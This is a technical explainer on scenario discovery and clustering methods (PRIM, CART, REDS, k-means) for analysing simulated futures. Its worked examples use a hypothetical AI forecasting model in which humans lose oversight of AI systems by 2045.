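# Scenario discovery and clustering in AI forecasting

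## What scenario discovery does and where it came from

Scenario discovery summarises many simulated futures. An analyst runs a model many times under different assumptions, marks the runs that end in some outcome of concern, and uses an algorithm to look for a short description of the assumptions that lead to that outcome. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, developed the method in the 2000s for long-range planning problems such as water supply. Clustering, a related family of methods, sorts runs into groups with similar results or features.

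Scenario discovery and clustering are useful in AI forecasting because forecasts usually depend on many uncertain inputs, such as how fast computing power grows, how much of AI research can be done by AI systems, and how soon governments act. A model with ten such inputs, each set to either a low or a high value, has 1,024 possible futures. With realistic ranges, the number of runs easily reaches many thousands, which is too many to read one by one. Readers need to know which combinations of inputs lead to the same result, and whether a sentence or two can describe them.

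### Cases, boxes and two ratios

An *input* is an uncertain quantity or condition that the analyst sets before working out a future. A *case* is one complete set of input values and the *outcome* it leads to. The *ensemble* is the collection of all cases.

In a hypothetical example, an analyst has a model of AI development with three inputs. The first is the yearly growth in the computing power used to train AI systems. The second is takeoff speed, which here means the time between the first AI system that matches human AI researchers and the first that far surpasses them. The third is the delay before governments require outside inspection of AI laboratories, which she varies from zero to eight years. The outcome is whether humans still have effective oversight of AI systems in 2045. She runs 1,000 cases, and humans lose oversight in 100 of them. Those 100 are her *cases of interest*, the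 cases whose outcome meets the condition she has chosen.

A *box* is a set of ranges, one for each input it restricts, that together describe a region of the input space. "Computing power more than quadruples each year, and takeoff lasts less than a year" is a box. It restricts two inputs and leaves the inspection delay free. Suppose that 80 of the 1,000 cases fall inside it and that humans lose oversight in 60 of those. Two ratios then measure how good the box is:

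- *coverage* = cases of interest inside the box ÷ all cases of interest = 60 ÷ 100 = 60%
- *density* = cases of interest inside the box ÷ all cases inside the box = 60 ÷ 80 = 75%

Only 10% of cases in the full ensemble end in loss of oversight, so the share inside the box is more than seven times as high, though the box misses 40 of these cases. The lecture notes *Scenario discovery* (2025) liken coverage to recall and density to precision, the two standard measures of a classifier in machine learning. The same tradeoff applies here, since a wider box usually includes more of the cases of interest but also more of the others.

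*Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a tutorial for the open-source package EMA Workbench, works through an ensemble of 882 cases, 89 of them of interest. The algorithm finds a box with a density of 1.0 and a coverage of 0.51, meaning that all 45 cases in the box are of interest and 44 other cases of interest lie outside it. But the box restricts six inputs at once, which makes it hard to explain to a policymaker. Analysts therefore weigh coverage and density against ease of interpretation, which is roughly a matter of how few inputs the box restricts.

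A *cluster* is a group of cases that are close together by a stated distance measure. Inputs are *dependent* when the value of one changes the probabilities of another's values. Correlation is the most familiar form of dependence. In the invented model, for example, rapid growth in computing power might well make a short takeoff more likely, and a short takeoff might frighten governments into early inspection.

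### Three questions that are easy to run together

People say "scenarios" when they want to know quite different things about an ensemble.

Scenario discovery in the strict sense identifies which inputs produce a chosen outcome. Analysts have to define beforehand what counts as a case of interest. The usual algorithms are the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), which finds a box by cutting away thin slices of the ensemble, and Classification and Regression Trees (CART), which split the ensemble repeatedly into smaller regions.

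Clustering instead groups outcomes that resemble one another. It doesn't require analysts to single out a bad outcome in advance, but they do have to choose a distance measure, and the groups depend on that choice. For example, two AI futures with the same level of automation in 2045 may be close together on one measure but far apart on another that also includes how they reached that level.

Consistency methods assess which combinations of conditions are plausible together, something that neither a box nor a cluster does. Experts judge how well pairs of conditions fit together, and a procedure keeps the combinations whose parts do not conflict. Where data on the inputs exist, a statistical model of their dependence can serve a similar purpose.

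A good answer to one of these questions can be a bad answer to another. A box may have perfect density but describe a combination of inputs that no informed person thinks could occur. Two cases in the same cluster may have reached similar outcomes for unrelated reasons, so that a policy that prevents one does nothing about the other. A coherent set of conditions may have no bearing on the outcome of concern.

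### From long-term policy analysis to an algorithm

Scenario discovery grew out of the general problem of planning for the distant future. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) asked how quantitative analysis could help with decisions whose effects last for decades, given the record of failed predictions. They argued that any single story about the long term, or any handful of stories, is bound to be wrong, and that a policy tuned to a best guess may fail when something else happens. They proposed that analysts consider large ensembles of hundreds to millions of futures and look for a robust strategy rather than an optimal one. A robust strategy performs reasonably well against the alternatives across many futures, and they argued that this robustness should come largely from adapting as new information arrives. They also recommended designing the analysis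 so that people can explore the ensemble interactively.

The book sets out a scheme for building such an ensemble, and later work kept it. Analysts list the policy levers that decision-makers control (L), the uncertainties outside their control (X), the measures by which people would rank the results (M), and the relationships that connect them (R), usually as a computer model. In the invented AI example, growth in computing power is an X, oversight in 2045 is an M, and the model is the R. The inspection delay is also an X, but it would be an L if the analyst were advising a government.

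In 2003 people still did much of the pattern-finding. The software drew what Lempert and colleagues called landscapes of plausible futures, users formed hypotheses by looking at them, and the computer then searched the ensemble for counterexamples. In an earlier climate-policy study, published in 2000, Robalino and Lempert used a model with thirty uncertain inputs and an ensemble of 1,611 futures. They picked out the five inputs most strongly correlated with mid-century emissions, then examined plot by plot how the competing policies performed across all ten pairs of those inputs. This works when the pattern shows up two inputs at a time, but is less promising for finding a combination of four.

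Groves and Lempert (2007), in *A New Analytic Method for Finding Policy-Relevant Scenarios*, used statistics for that step. They ran simulation models of California water management many times and analyzed the results statistically to identify the scenarios most important to planners' choices. Bryant (2009), in *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms*, presented a software package for the task. He described scenario discovery as the use of algorithms to identify sets of future conditions that may lead to unacceptable policy outcomes, so that decision-makers can hedge against them. Bryant and Lempert set out the full approach in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2010), the paper that later users generally cite for it.

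The word "scenario" changed meaning over time, which can confuse anyone who reads the sources in order. In 2003, Lempert and colleagues used it for a single case, made up of one guess about how the world works and one choice of strategy. In scenario discovery, a scenario is a region that contains many cases.

The new method competed with a much older practice that also had roots at RAND and that planners at Shell later made famous. A group chooses two driving forces, gives each a high and a low end, and writes a story for each of the four combinations. For AI, the two forces might be the pace of progress and the strength of governance. Bryant and Lempert acknowledge, in a passage that *Scenario discovery* quotes, that such stories capture the imagination and make it easier for decision-makers to consider inconvenient futures. But the group chooses the two forces before anyone has worked out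 a single outcome, and people who dislike the resulting stories can call the choice arbitrary or biased. They are often partly right.

Scenario discovery reverses the order. Analysts generate the cases first, then analyze them to find which inputs matter, however many the data support. This requires a model that can run hundreds of times, which a group working at a whiteboard does not need. The objection about arbitrary choices still applies in part, because an analyst decides which inputs go into the model and over what ranges they vary, and no algorithm can find a dependence on something the model leaves out.

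### The place of scenario discovery in Robust Decision Making

RAND's researchers built scenario discovery as one part of a larger procedure, Robust Decision Making. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe it as running an analysis backward. The usual sequence is to predict and then act: agree on a best estimate of the future, then work out the best response to it. Robust Decision Making begins with a plan already under consideration and looks for the futures in which that plan fails. It has four steps:

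1. Decision structuring: the participants define goals, uncertainties and choices.
2. Case generation: analysts run the model to see how a proposed policy performs in each of many plausible futures.
3. Scenario discovery: statistical analysis and visual displays identify the conditions under which the policy does badly.
4. Trade-off analysis: the participants judge whether a remedy for those weaknesses is worth adopting.

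Participants often learn something in the third step that leads them back to the first with a new option to test.

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a wholesale water supplier in Southern California, worked through this process with RAND. Its 2005 plan relied on a 75% increase in groundwater use and a 600% increase in recycled water, and did not account for climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 cases up to the year 2030. The agency counted the plan as failing if its total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the best estimate, which happened in about 120 cases. Three of the six uncertain inputs mattered, but only in combination: a fall in precipitation of at least 10%, a drop of at least 3% in the share of precipitation that percolates into the aquifers, and larger-than-expected climate effects on imported water. A grid with two axes cannot represent a combination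 of three conditions.

The agency then compared remedies. Keeping the same near-term actions but reviewing the gap between supply and demand every five years, and making corrections when it grew too large, cut the number of high-cost cases from about 120 to about 30. The agency chose this adaptive version and added some extra early spending on recycling and on storing surplus water, which reduced the number to 25. Lempert and colleagues say the original plan should do reasonably well unless all three conditions hold, but they do not report coverage or density for the combination, so readers cannot tell how many of the 120 failures it accounts for.

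### Deep uncertainty, and why the sampling matters

None of this required anyone to say how likely a dry future was. This is deliberate and comes from the idea of *deep uncertainty*, a situation in which the parties to a decision do not know, or do not agree on, the right model or the probabilities of its inputs. In 2003, Lempert and colleagues also included disagreement about how to value the outcomes. Later definitions, such as the one in Lempert (2017), in *Scenarios Emergent!*, cover only the likelihood of different futures and the link between actions and consequences. In practice, disagreement about values still arises in choosing the cases of interest, as when the water agency settled on 20%.

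The argument for leaving probabilities out is that, under deep uncertainty, requiring people to agree on numbers leads either to gridlock, because they fight over the projections, or to overconfidence, because they act on projections that turn out wrong. RAND's analysis of American terrorism insurance is a strong example of working without agreed probabilities. In 2007 Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for insurers, and wanted to know if the guarantee saved taxpayers money. RAND ran a model over thousands of combinations of 17 inputs. Two inputs did most to distinguish the cases where the guarantee saved taxpayers money from those where it cost them money: the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in damage, and the share of uninsured losses that a future Congress would compensate.

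The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had concluded that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money. Having no way to represent uncertainty about future Congresses, they had assumed that the compensation would be zero. According to Lempert and colleagues, almost any other assumption reverses the answer. A member of Congress did not need a probability for the behaviour of her successors to find that useful. She only had to ask herself whether zero was believable. (Congress did renew the guarantee. That the analysis contributed significantly to the debate is RAND's own assessment.)

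So analysts can bring in probabilities at the end, by asking what one would have to believe to prefer one option to another. But coverage and density are both calculated by counting cases in the ensemble, so whatever rule the analyst uses to draw the inputs already acts as a set of weights. Talk of avoiding probabilities tends to hide this.

In the invented AI model, suppose that humans lose oversight inside the box exactly when inspection takes more than two years to arrive. The analyst sampled the delay evenly from zero to eight years, so six-eighths of the cases in the box are cases of interest, which gives the 75% density she reported. A colleague who thinks four years is the longest credible delay samples evenly from zero to four and finds a density of 50% for the same box and model. Density therefore depends on how the analyst samples the inputs that the box leaves free. Someone can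 read it as the probability that humans lose oversight when computing power grows fast and takeoff is short only if they accept that sampling as a description of the world.

The same applies to comparisons between plans. When the water agency compared 120 failures with 30 or 25, it counted each of the 200 cases equally. A sample with more dry futures would have produced different totals.

Analysts commonly sample each input uniformly across its range and independently of the others. This can seem a neutral way to represent ignorance about a single input, but doing it for several inputs at once is a stronger assumption, because it treats every combination of values as equally likely. In the AI model, very fast growth in computing power would then be paired with a slow takeoff as often as if the two were unrelated.

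## Finding the inputs behind a chosen outcome

Independent, uniformly sampled inputs are seldom realistic, but they make it possible to compare what an algorithm finds with an exact answer. Take a reduced version of the invented AI model with three inputs, each on a scale from 0 to 1: compute growth *g*, takeoff speed *s* and governance capacity *v*. Takeoff has the same meaning as before, so a high *s* means a short takeoff. Governance capacity replaces the inspection delay. Humans lose oversight when

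g + s − v > 1

Humans lose oversight when (1 − g) + (1 − s) + v < 1, where g is growth, s is takeoff speed and v is the strength of governance. Fast growth can therefore make up for a slower takeoff, and vice versa, while strong governance offsets both. If all three inputs are drawn independently and evenly from 0 to 1, humans lose oversight in exactly one-sixth of cases, because the three terms on the left are also spread evenly from 0 to 1, and three such numbers add up to less than 1 one time in six.

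Anyone can read the rule off the formula in this example, but a real forecasting model has no line that states it, and the algorithm works only from the list of cases.

### How PRIM cuts a box

The statisticians Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher published PRIM in 1999 as a general tool for finding regions of a dataset where some variable is unusually high. RAND's researchers adapted it by labeling each case yes or no, according to whether it had the chosen outcome.

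1. The analyst chooses a threshold for the outcome and marks each case 1 if it is a case of interest and 0 if it is not.
2. PRIM starts with a box that contains the whole ensemble.
3. For each continuous input, it tries removing a thin slice, often 5% of the cases in the box, from the low end and then from the high end. For an input made up of categories, it tries removing one category at a time.
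4. It keeps the cut that most improves an objective, which in the simplest version is the density of what remains.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 on the smaller box until the box holds too few cases to go on.
6. It then tries adding slices back, in case an early cut went too far.
7. The analyst looks at the whole series of nested boxes, called the peeling trajectory, and chooses one.

Analysts usually call the cutting *peeling* and the adding back *pasting*. In *REDS*, Arzamasov and Böhm (2019) found that pasting made a negligible difference in their experiments, and many studies leave it out. If one box misses too much, the analyst can remove the cases it contains and run PRIM again on the rest. Uncertain Futures, an online guide to such methods, calls this the covering stage.

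If an ensemble has N⁺ cases of interest, and a box contains n cases, of which n⁺ are of interest, then coverage is n⁺ / N⁺ and density is n⁺ / n. With several boxes, n and n⁺ count the cases that fall in at least one of them.

In the three-input example, PRIM has six possible first cuts. Removing the lowest 5% of *g* raises density from 16.7% to 17.5%, because humans almost never lose oversight when compute grows that slowly. Removing the highest 5% of *g* lowers density to 15.0%. Cutting low *s* or high *v* raises density as much as cutting low *g*, so with a very large ensemble PRIM makes these three cuts in turn and the box shrinks evenly towards the dangerous corner. With 1,000 cases, each slice holds only 50, and the low-*g*, low-*s* and high-*v* slices will usually contain no cases of interest, so the choice between them is arbitrary.

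PRIM is called "patient" because each cut removes only a thin slice of the ensemble. It takes about 40 cuts to get down to an eighth of the ensemble, so a single poor cut does limited damage, and later cuts can partly compensate for it.

### Why a slanted boundary forces a tradeoff

An idealised peeling trajectory for the example is a series of boxes in which *g* and *s* are above *a* and *v* is below 1 − *a*, with *a* rising from zero.

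| *a* | Share of all cases in the box | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 16.7% |
| 1/3 | 29.6% | 88.9% | 50% |
| 1/2 | 12.5% | 62.5% | 83.3% |
| 2/3 | 3.7% | 22.2% | 100% |

For *a* up to 1/2, coverage is 1 − 3a³. Density is coverage times one-sixth, divided by the box's share of all cases, (1 − a)³.

The sides of a box run parallel to the axes, so they can't match the slanted plane that separates keeping oversight from losing it. The safest corner of the box is at *g* = *a*, *s* = *a* and *v* = 1 − *a*, where *g* + *s* − *v* equals 3*a* − 1. The box has a density of 100% only if this value is at least 1, which requires *a* to be at least 2/3. But a box that small leaves out a case with *g* and *s* both at 0.95 and *v* at 0.5, where *g* + *s* − *v* is 1.4 and humans lose oversight by a wide margin.

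An uneven box does no better. For a pure box, the three side lengths can add up to at most 1, and their product is then largest when each is 1/3. So no single box with perfect density can cover more than 22.2% of the cases of interest. At the other extreme, humans can lose oversight with *g* barely above zero, provided *s* is near 1 and *v* near 0, so only the whole cube covers everything. More data would not help, and neither would a better search, because the limit comes from describing a slanted region with one box. Further boxes can fill in the gaps like a staircase, at the price of a longer description. (Methods that rotate the box come up later, with correlated inputs.)

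An analyst therefore has to choose, and there is a good argument for using judgement rather than a fixed formula. Arzamasov and Böhm consider a model with one input that runs from 0 to some upper limit *h*. The outcome of interest always occurs below 1, occurs half the time on average between 1 and 2, and never occurs above 2. The range from 0 to 1 has a density of 100% and a coverage of 67%, while the range from 0 to 2 has a density of 75% and a coverage of 100%. Many algorithms return only the box that scores best on a fixed formula. One common formula multiplies the box's share of all cases by the amount its density exceeds the overall average. The short range scores higher when *h* is below 3 and the long one when *h* is above 3, so adding futures in which the outcome never occurs can change which box the algorithm returns. PRIM's trajectory contains both ranges whatever *h* is, and the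 slope of the density-coverage curve changes suddenly at each.

### Moving the outcome threshold

The analyst chooses the threshold that PRIM uses, and a different threshold can lead to a different box. If the analyst counts only severe losses of oversight, where *g* + *s* − *v* exceeds 1.2, the share of cases of interest falls from 16.7% to 8.5%. The density of the box with *a* = 1/2 then falls from 83.3% to 57.5%, and its coverage rises from 62.5% to 84.2%. With a threshold of 0.8, the same box has a density of 96.4% and a coverage of 42.4%. To restore the original density and coverage under the stricter threshold, the analyst would have to report a different-sounding scenario, with *g* and *s* above 0.6 and *v* below 0.4.

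In this model the box moves smoothly with the threshold. In a model with a tipping point, the box could shift abruptly, since a small change in the threshold may bring in a new group of cases that arise in a different way. OSeMOSYS-RDM's *PRIM Analysis*, a guide to software for energy planning, advises users to test how sensitive their boxes are to the threshold. This takes almost no extra work, because the analyst can reuse the same model runs and only has to relabel them using the new threshold.

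### CART splits the whole ensemble

CART starts from the same marked cases but divides the ensemble instead of cutting it down. At each step it looks for the single split, on one input at one value, that leaves the two sides as unmixed as possible. The usual measure of mixture is Gini impurity:

impurity = 1 − (f₁² + f₂² + … + fₘ²)

where each f is the share of cases in one outcome class. It is zero when all cases belong to the same class. CART then splits each side again in the same way, until a region is pure enough or small enough, or the tree reaches a set depth.

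In the three-input example, the best first split on *g* falls at about 0.64 (an equivalent split on *s* or *v* does equally well). Humans lose oversight in 34% of cases above that value and 7% of cases below it. But 26% of all the cases of interest are still below the split, and later splits have to recover them in separate regions with their own limits. PRIM's first cut removes about one in 8,000 of the cases of interest.

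PRIM produces a series of nested boxes from which the analyst chooses. CART divides the whole input space into non-overlapping regions, and the analyst keeps those where most cases are of interest. Several of these regions may describe much the same future with slightly different limits, because an early split divided it.

Lempert, Bryant and Bankes compared CART and PRIM in 2008, using test data with a known answer. ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel (2026), in *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery*, describe the data as four simple shapes built from tapered and intersecting barrels, placed in a space of three inputs and again in one of ten. CART could run without supervision, but it tended to produce many boxes, some of them lopsided. PRIM sometimes restricted too many inputs or put two separate regions into one box, though a user who watches the trajectory can often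 catch these errors. The RAND team concluded that neither algorithm was superior.

### Checking whether a box is an accident

In 2010, Bryant and Lempert used scenario discovery to find the conditions under which a proposed US policy would cost too much. The policy would have required 25% of the country's electricity and motor fuel to come from renewable sources by 2025. They ran an existing simulation model while varying nine continuous inputs, including the cost of producing biofuel, the supply of cheap biomass, the fuel yield per ton and drivers' response to higher prices. They chose 882 cases by Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads the cases evenly over the range of each input. The EMA Workbench tutorial uses the same cases.

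The tutorial's box, which fits 45 cases perfectly with limits on six inputs, should be treated with suspicion. With so few cases, at least one input will nearly always have extreme values that happen to contain no cases of interest, and PRIM will cut there. Bryant and Lempert proposed a significance test for each restricted input, which they called a quasi-p-value. The analyst removes the limits on one input, keeps all the others, and notes the density *q* of the larger box. If the limits on that input had no effect, the *n* cases in the original box would be like *n* random draws, each with a chance *q* of being a case of interest. The quasi-p-value is the probability that such draws would produce at least n⁺ cases of interest, where n⁺ is the number in the original box.

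Suppose a box holds 20 cases, 15 of them of interest. Removing the limit on compute growth lowers the density, or share of cases of interest, from 75% to 30%. At 30%, the chance that 15 or more of 20 randomly drawn cases would be of interest is about 0.00004, so the limit clearly helps to pick out those cases. Removing the limit on another input lowers the density only to 60%. The chance is then about 0.13, and the analyst would do well to drop that limit and report a simpler box. These probabilities are called quasi-p-values because PRIM has already searched the same cases for limits that raise density, which makes low values easier to get than in an ordinary test.

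Resampling is the other standard check. The analyst reruns PRIM on random subsets of the ensemble, picks the box from each run that is closest to the original in coverage or density, and counts how often these boxes restrict each input. Kwakkel's *A generalized many-objective optimization approach for scenario discovery* reports these frequencies for the nine inputs of the renewable-energy model. They range from 50% to 70% when boxes are matched on coverage and from 80% to 100% when they are matched on density.

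In the second set, even the weakest of the nine inputs appears in 80% of runs, so a high frequency no longer separates inputs that matter from inputs that do not. PRIM has to make many cuts to reach such a high density, and the late ones can restrict almost any input. Kwakkel presents the table as evidence that PRIM tends to overfit.

*Scenario Discovery via Rule Extraction* (Arzamasov, 2019) gives an example in which PRIM restricts inputs that have no effect on the outcome. Apart from a few deliberately wrong labels, the outcome occurs when the first of five inputs exceeds 0.6 and the second exceeds 0.8. A sample of 100 cases contained only nine that met both conditions. Those nine points left gaps at the ends of the other three inputs' ranges, so PRIM restricted two of those inputs as well.

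Repeated sampling is good at exposing this kind of mistake because the empty strips will be in different places in a second ensemble. Arzamasov uses this idea to define a measure called *consistency*. An algorithm finds one box in each of two equal-sized ensembles from the same model, and consistency is the volume the two boxes share divided by the volume they cover together. A box that reflects the model should score close to 1. Consistency has to be used alongside other measures, since an algorithm that always returned the whole input space would score perfectly.

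Checking consistency can also reveal a problem with the search. PRIM is a hill climber, which means it takes the best next step without planning ahead. *Improving scenario discovery by bagging random boxes* (Kwakkel, Cunningham and Pruyt, 2014) points out that PRIM therefore has the usual defects of such methods, including getting stuck on a result that is only the best in its neighbourhood. CART has the same weakness more severely because each of its steps is much larger.

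In a hypothetical model, humans lose oversight when compute growth (*g*) and takeoff speed (*s*) are both above 0.5, because events move too fast for them, or both below 0.5, because they grow complacent. Cases of interest then make up half of every slice at the edge of the ensemble, the same share as in the whole ensemble, so no first cut raises the density and PRIM picks one by chance. If it removes the lowest values of *g*, the share in the slice with the lowest *s* drops to 47%, so PRIM removes that slice next and ends at "both high". If it removes the highest values of *g*, it ends at "both low". Either box has perfect density and 50% coverage. Judged by a count of restricted inputs, the runs would seem to agree perfectly, because every run restricts both *g* and *s*. Only a comparison of the boxes themselves shows that some runs found the opposite corner.

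Some errors remain after any amount of resampling because each new sample repeats them. The threshold and input ranges stay the same. In the first example, every large ensemble leads to a box that cannot follow the slanted boundary.

### Mixed inputs and more than two outcomes

The basic objective in step 4 can favor removing too many cases at once when some inputs are categories, such as which of six economic growth paths the world follows. A slice of a continuous input removes 5% of the cases, while a category may contain a third of them. Suppose a box holds 100 cases, 20 of them of interest. Dropping a category with 40 cases, 5 of them of interest, raises density from 20% to 25%, while dropping a slice of 5 cases, none of interest, raises it only to 21%. PRIM chooses the larger gain, so it drops the category and loses a quarter of the cases of interest in one step.

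In *Improving scenario discovery for handling heterogeneous uncertainties and multinomial classified outcomes*, Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen (2016) tested two remedies that Friedman and Fisher had suggested. The first divides the gain in density by the number of cases removed. In the example above, the category scores 0.125 percentage points per case and the slice about 0.21, so the slice is chosen. The second remedy also multiplies the score by the number of cases that remain.

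Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen compared the first remedy with the original objective on three sets of cases, and tested the second remedy only on the third set. On the 882 renewable-energy cases, where all inputs are continuous, the results were the same until density reached 100%. On 286 cases from a model of the world economy and climate, with inputs set to a few whole-number levels, the differences were small. The third set came from a model of the European energy system with 46 inputs of every type, run 20,000 times to find out when emissions trading performs poorly. On these cases, both remedies gave better coverage and density than the original. Since the new objectives never did noticeably worse, they recommend making one of them the default.

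An AI forecaster might want to tell apart futures with secure oversight, contested oversight and no oversight. Ordinary PRIM has to treat each of these as a separate yes-or-no question, so the boxes it finds may overlap. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen also tried to extend PRIM to more than two outcomes by replacing density with Gini impurity, the measure CART uses, so that it could look for any box dominated by one class. They tested this on the same 286 cases, which earlier researchers had sorted into five classes that match standard climate scenarios and a sixth for everything else.

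The older approach of one question at a time did surprisingly well. It found a short description for each of the five classes, with no sign of overlap, though quality varied. The box for the fourth class contained 21 of its cases and only 3 others, while the box for the second contained 13 of its 28. PRIM with Gini impurity described two classes well and failed to find the fourth. CART divided the cases into 15 regions, some very pure but tiny. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen call the results inconclusive and suggest running all three. One set of 286 cases can't settle much, but PRIM with Gini impurity doesn't look like an obvious replacement for the older approach, because it found nothing for a class that the older approach described well.

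### When simulations are few

Some models take hours per run, and an analyst may have hundreds of cases, not tens of thousands. PRIM then runs short of evidence in its later steps. It estimates the share of cases of interest in each slice from the cases that happen to be in it. If the true share is μ and the slice holds n′ cases, the variance of the estimate is

μ(1 − μ) / n′

The first 5% slice of a 400-case ensemble holds 20 cases. After 30 cuts, a slice holds about four, so PRIM chooses between inputs based on about four cases each.

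REDS (Rule Extraction for Discovering Scenarios) adds a predictive model between the simulation and PRIM. The analyst trains a model such as a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on the simulated cases. She then draws many new input combinations from the same distribution, uses the forest to predict their outcomes without rerunning the simulation, and runs PRIM on the predictions. The forest is too complex to read as a scenario, but PRIM still produces an ordinary box. Each slice now contains many points, so the sampling error almost disappears and the forest's prediction error takes its place. REDS is an improvement when the forest's error is smaller than the sampling error it replaces.

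Arzamasov's tests used 32 mathematical functions and one simulation of an electricity grid, in ensembles of 400, 800 and 1,600 cases, with 50 repetitions each. The forest labelled 100,000 new points, and the tests scored the boxes against a separate set of 10,000 true outcomes. With 400 cases, the final box's average density was 81.1% for ordinary PRIM and 91.4% with the forest. Average consistency rose from 42.6% to 53.3%. On the 19 functions where some inputs have no effect, ordinary PRIM wrongly restricted an average of 2.8 such inputs, compared with 0.1 for the forest version.

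Arzamasov claims that REDS saves about 75% of simulation runs, based on ordinary PRIM needing 1,600 cases to reach a density of 91.1%. The revised version of *REDS*, published in 2021, gives 50–75%, depending on the quality measure.

On the electricity grid, PRIM surprisingly did better with 200 points labelled by a forest than with the 400 real cases used to train that forest. This is because the forest can give each point a probability. A label of 0.7 carries more information about what happens nearby than a plain yes, and it varies less from sample to sample. However, the boxes from the smallest ensembles were slightly less consistent than PRIM's. Arzamasov attributes this to the boxes' smaller size, which leaves less room for overlap.

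These gains depend on how well the forest approximates the model. Most of the test functions are explicit formulas, and a forecasting model with abrupt feedbacks could be harder to learn from 400 cases. An analyst can check the forest's accuracy by holding back some real cases from training and comparing its predictions with their outcomes.

### Searching more widely

Other researchers have kept the real cases and changed the search. In the *bagged boxes* of Kwakkel, Cunningham and Pruyt, PRIM runs many times, each time on a random resample of the cases and a random selection of the inputs. The analyst pools all the boxes and keeps those that no other box beats on both coverage and density. Starting from different inputs gives the search a chance to escape a bad early cut. The authors demonstrated it on failed transitions in the European energy system. (Arzamasov prefers the name *bumping*,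 since bagging properly means averaging many models, and nothing here gets averaged.)

Bagging gave a modest benefit in Arzamasov's tests. He scored each method by the area under its curve of density against coverage, which rates the whole trajectory at once. With 400 cases, bagged boxes scored 42.8, plain PRIM 41.3 and REDS 48.7. With 1,600 cases, plain PRIM scored higher than bagged boxes, 49.1 to 48.3. Bagged boxes restricted far fewer irrelevant inputs than PRIM, but partly because each run had only a few inputs to choose from.

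Kwakkel observed that analysts want high coverage, high density and few restricted inputs, but PRIM optimizes only density and leaves the other two for afterwards. His *many-objective search* instead uses an evolutionary algorithm, which maintains a population of boxes, changes their limits at random, and keeps those that no other box beats on all three criteria. The quasi-p-value filters out boxes with accidental limits. For comparison, Kwakkel also improved how PRIM is used by running it on every combination of the significant inputs and merging the results. The evolutionary search did slightly better on the renewable-energy and European energy cases, but it required a lot of computation. Running ordinary PRIM more thoroughly may therefore provide most of the benefit.

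### Where the algorithms stand in 2026

A common weakness of these comparisons is that nearly every team designed its own test. Ter Horst and colleagues at Delft University of Technology found only four earlier evaluations of scenario discovery algorithms and judged all of them ad hoc. They built a shared set of eight test shapes with slanted or curved edges. Users can add irrelevant inputs and a fuzzy boundary where the two kinds of case mix.

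Their first trial compared PRIM and CART with HHCART(D), a tree method whose splits can run at an angle. Each split can use a weighted sum of several inputs, so in principle the method could reproduce a boundary like g + s − v = 1 directly. They drew 10,000 points for each of two flat shapes, a rectangle rotated 45 degrees and a barbell.

| Shape | Method | Regions | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
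| Rectangle | PRIM | 1 | 79% | 80% |
| Rectangle | CART | 3 | 70% | 86% |
| Rectangle | HHCART(D) | 2 | 80% | 84% |
| Barbell | PRIM | 2 | 68% | 93% |
| Barbell | CART | 4 | 77% | 90% |
| Barbell | HHCART(D) | 1 | 88% | 79% |

HHCART(D) failed to find the four slanted lines that would have described the rectangle exactly. It tests only a limited set of angles at each step, and like CART it picks the best immediate split without considering later ones. Its single region for the barbell needs four inequalities, each involving a weighted sum of inputs, and few policymakers would want to discuss something like a weighted sum of economic growth and fuel prices.

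ter Horst and colleagues conclude that PRIM is still the algorithm of choice. That fits the table, though the evidence is thin: two shapes with two inputs each, and PRIM boxes that the researchers selected by hand. They didn't include REDS in the trial. They also note that few of the proposed improvements have caught on. The exception is Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen's new objective, which spread because it became the default setting in the most widely used software, the EMA Workbench.

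## Grouping futures by their outcomes

PRIM and CART need a yes-or-no label for every case, and a threshold on a single outcome can be a crude way to assign one. *Behavior-Based Scenario Discovery* (Steinmann, 2018) gives the example of two runs in which a quantity either stays constant or oscillates around the same level. A threshold on the average treats the two runs alike, while a threshold on the maximum separates them. Whether a threshold on the value in a single year separates them depends on the year chosen.

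With clustering, the analyst groups runs by how similar their outcomes are, instead of dividing them at a threshold. She ignores the inputs at this stage. For each cluster, she then marks its members as the cases of interest and searches for a box that separates them from all the other runs. Each search has its own coverage and density.

Kwakkel, Auping and Pruyt, in *Dynamic scenario discovery under deep uncertainty*, applied this approach to the future of copper. They ran two models, which represent demand differently, over wide ranges of inputs. They then clustered the results as time series and used PRIM to find the conditions behind the undesirable ones. Gerst, Wang and Borsuk (2013), in *Discovering plausible energy and economic futures under global change*, extended scenario discovery to several energy and economic outcomes at once. They were concerned that traditional storylines may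 not fit the models that use them, and that it is hard to tell whether a handful of storylines covers the possible outcomes. They grouped the runs by all the outcomes together, without fixing a threshold in advance, and then looked for the inputs behind each group. They judged by eye how well the groups separated.

### How k-means and hierarchical clustering work

The method called *k-means* sorts cases into *k* clusters so that each case is close to the average of its own cluster. (Researchers have also applied it to survey answers about AI futures, which come up later.) If *x* is the list of outcomes for one case and *m*ⱼ is the average of the cases in cluster *j*, k-means looks for the grouping with the smallest value of

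J = sum over all clusters j of [ sum over the cases x in cluster j of ‖x − mⱼ‖² ]

where ‖x − mⱼ‖ is the straight-line distance between the case and the average. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Choose *k*, and pick *k* cases at random as the first centres.
2. Assign every case to its nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the average of the cases assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no case changes cluster.

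Neither step 2 nor step 3 can raise J, so the procedure always stops, but it may stop at a poor grouping. For example, suppose four invented runs of an AI forecasting model reach automated coding, the point at which AI systems can do all the programming at an AI company, in either 2028 or 2032. Takeoff, which here means the time from automated coding to AI systems that far surpass human AI researchers, lasts either one year or two. There is one run for each combination. If k-means starts with the two 2028 runs as its centres, it groups the runs by takeoff length, moves both centres to 2030, and stops with J = 16. Grouping them by the date of automated coding gives J = 1. Analysts therefore repeat the procedure from many random starts and keep the result with the lowest J.

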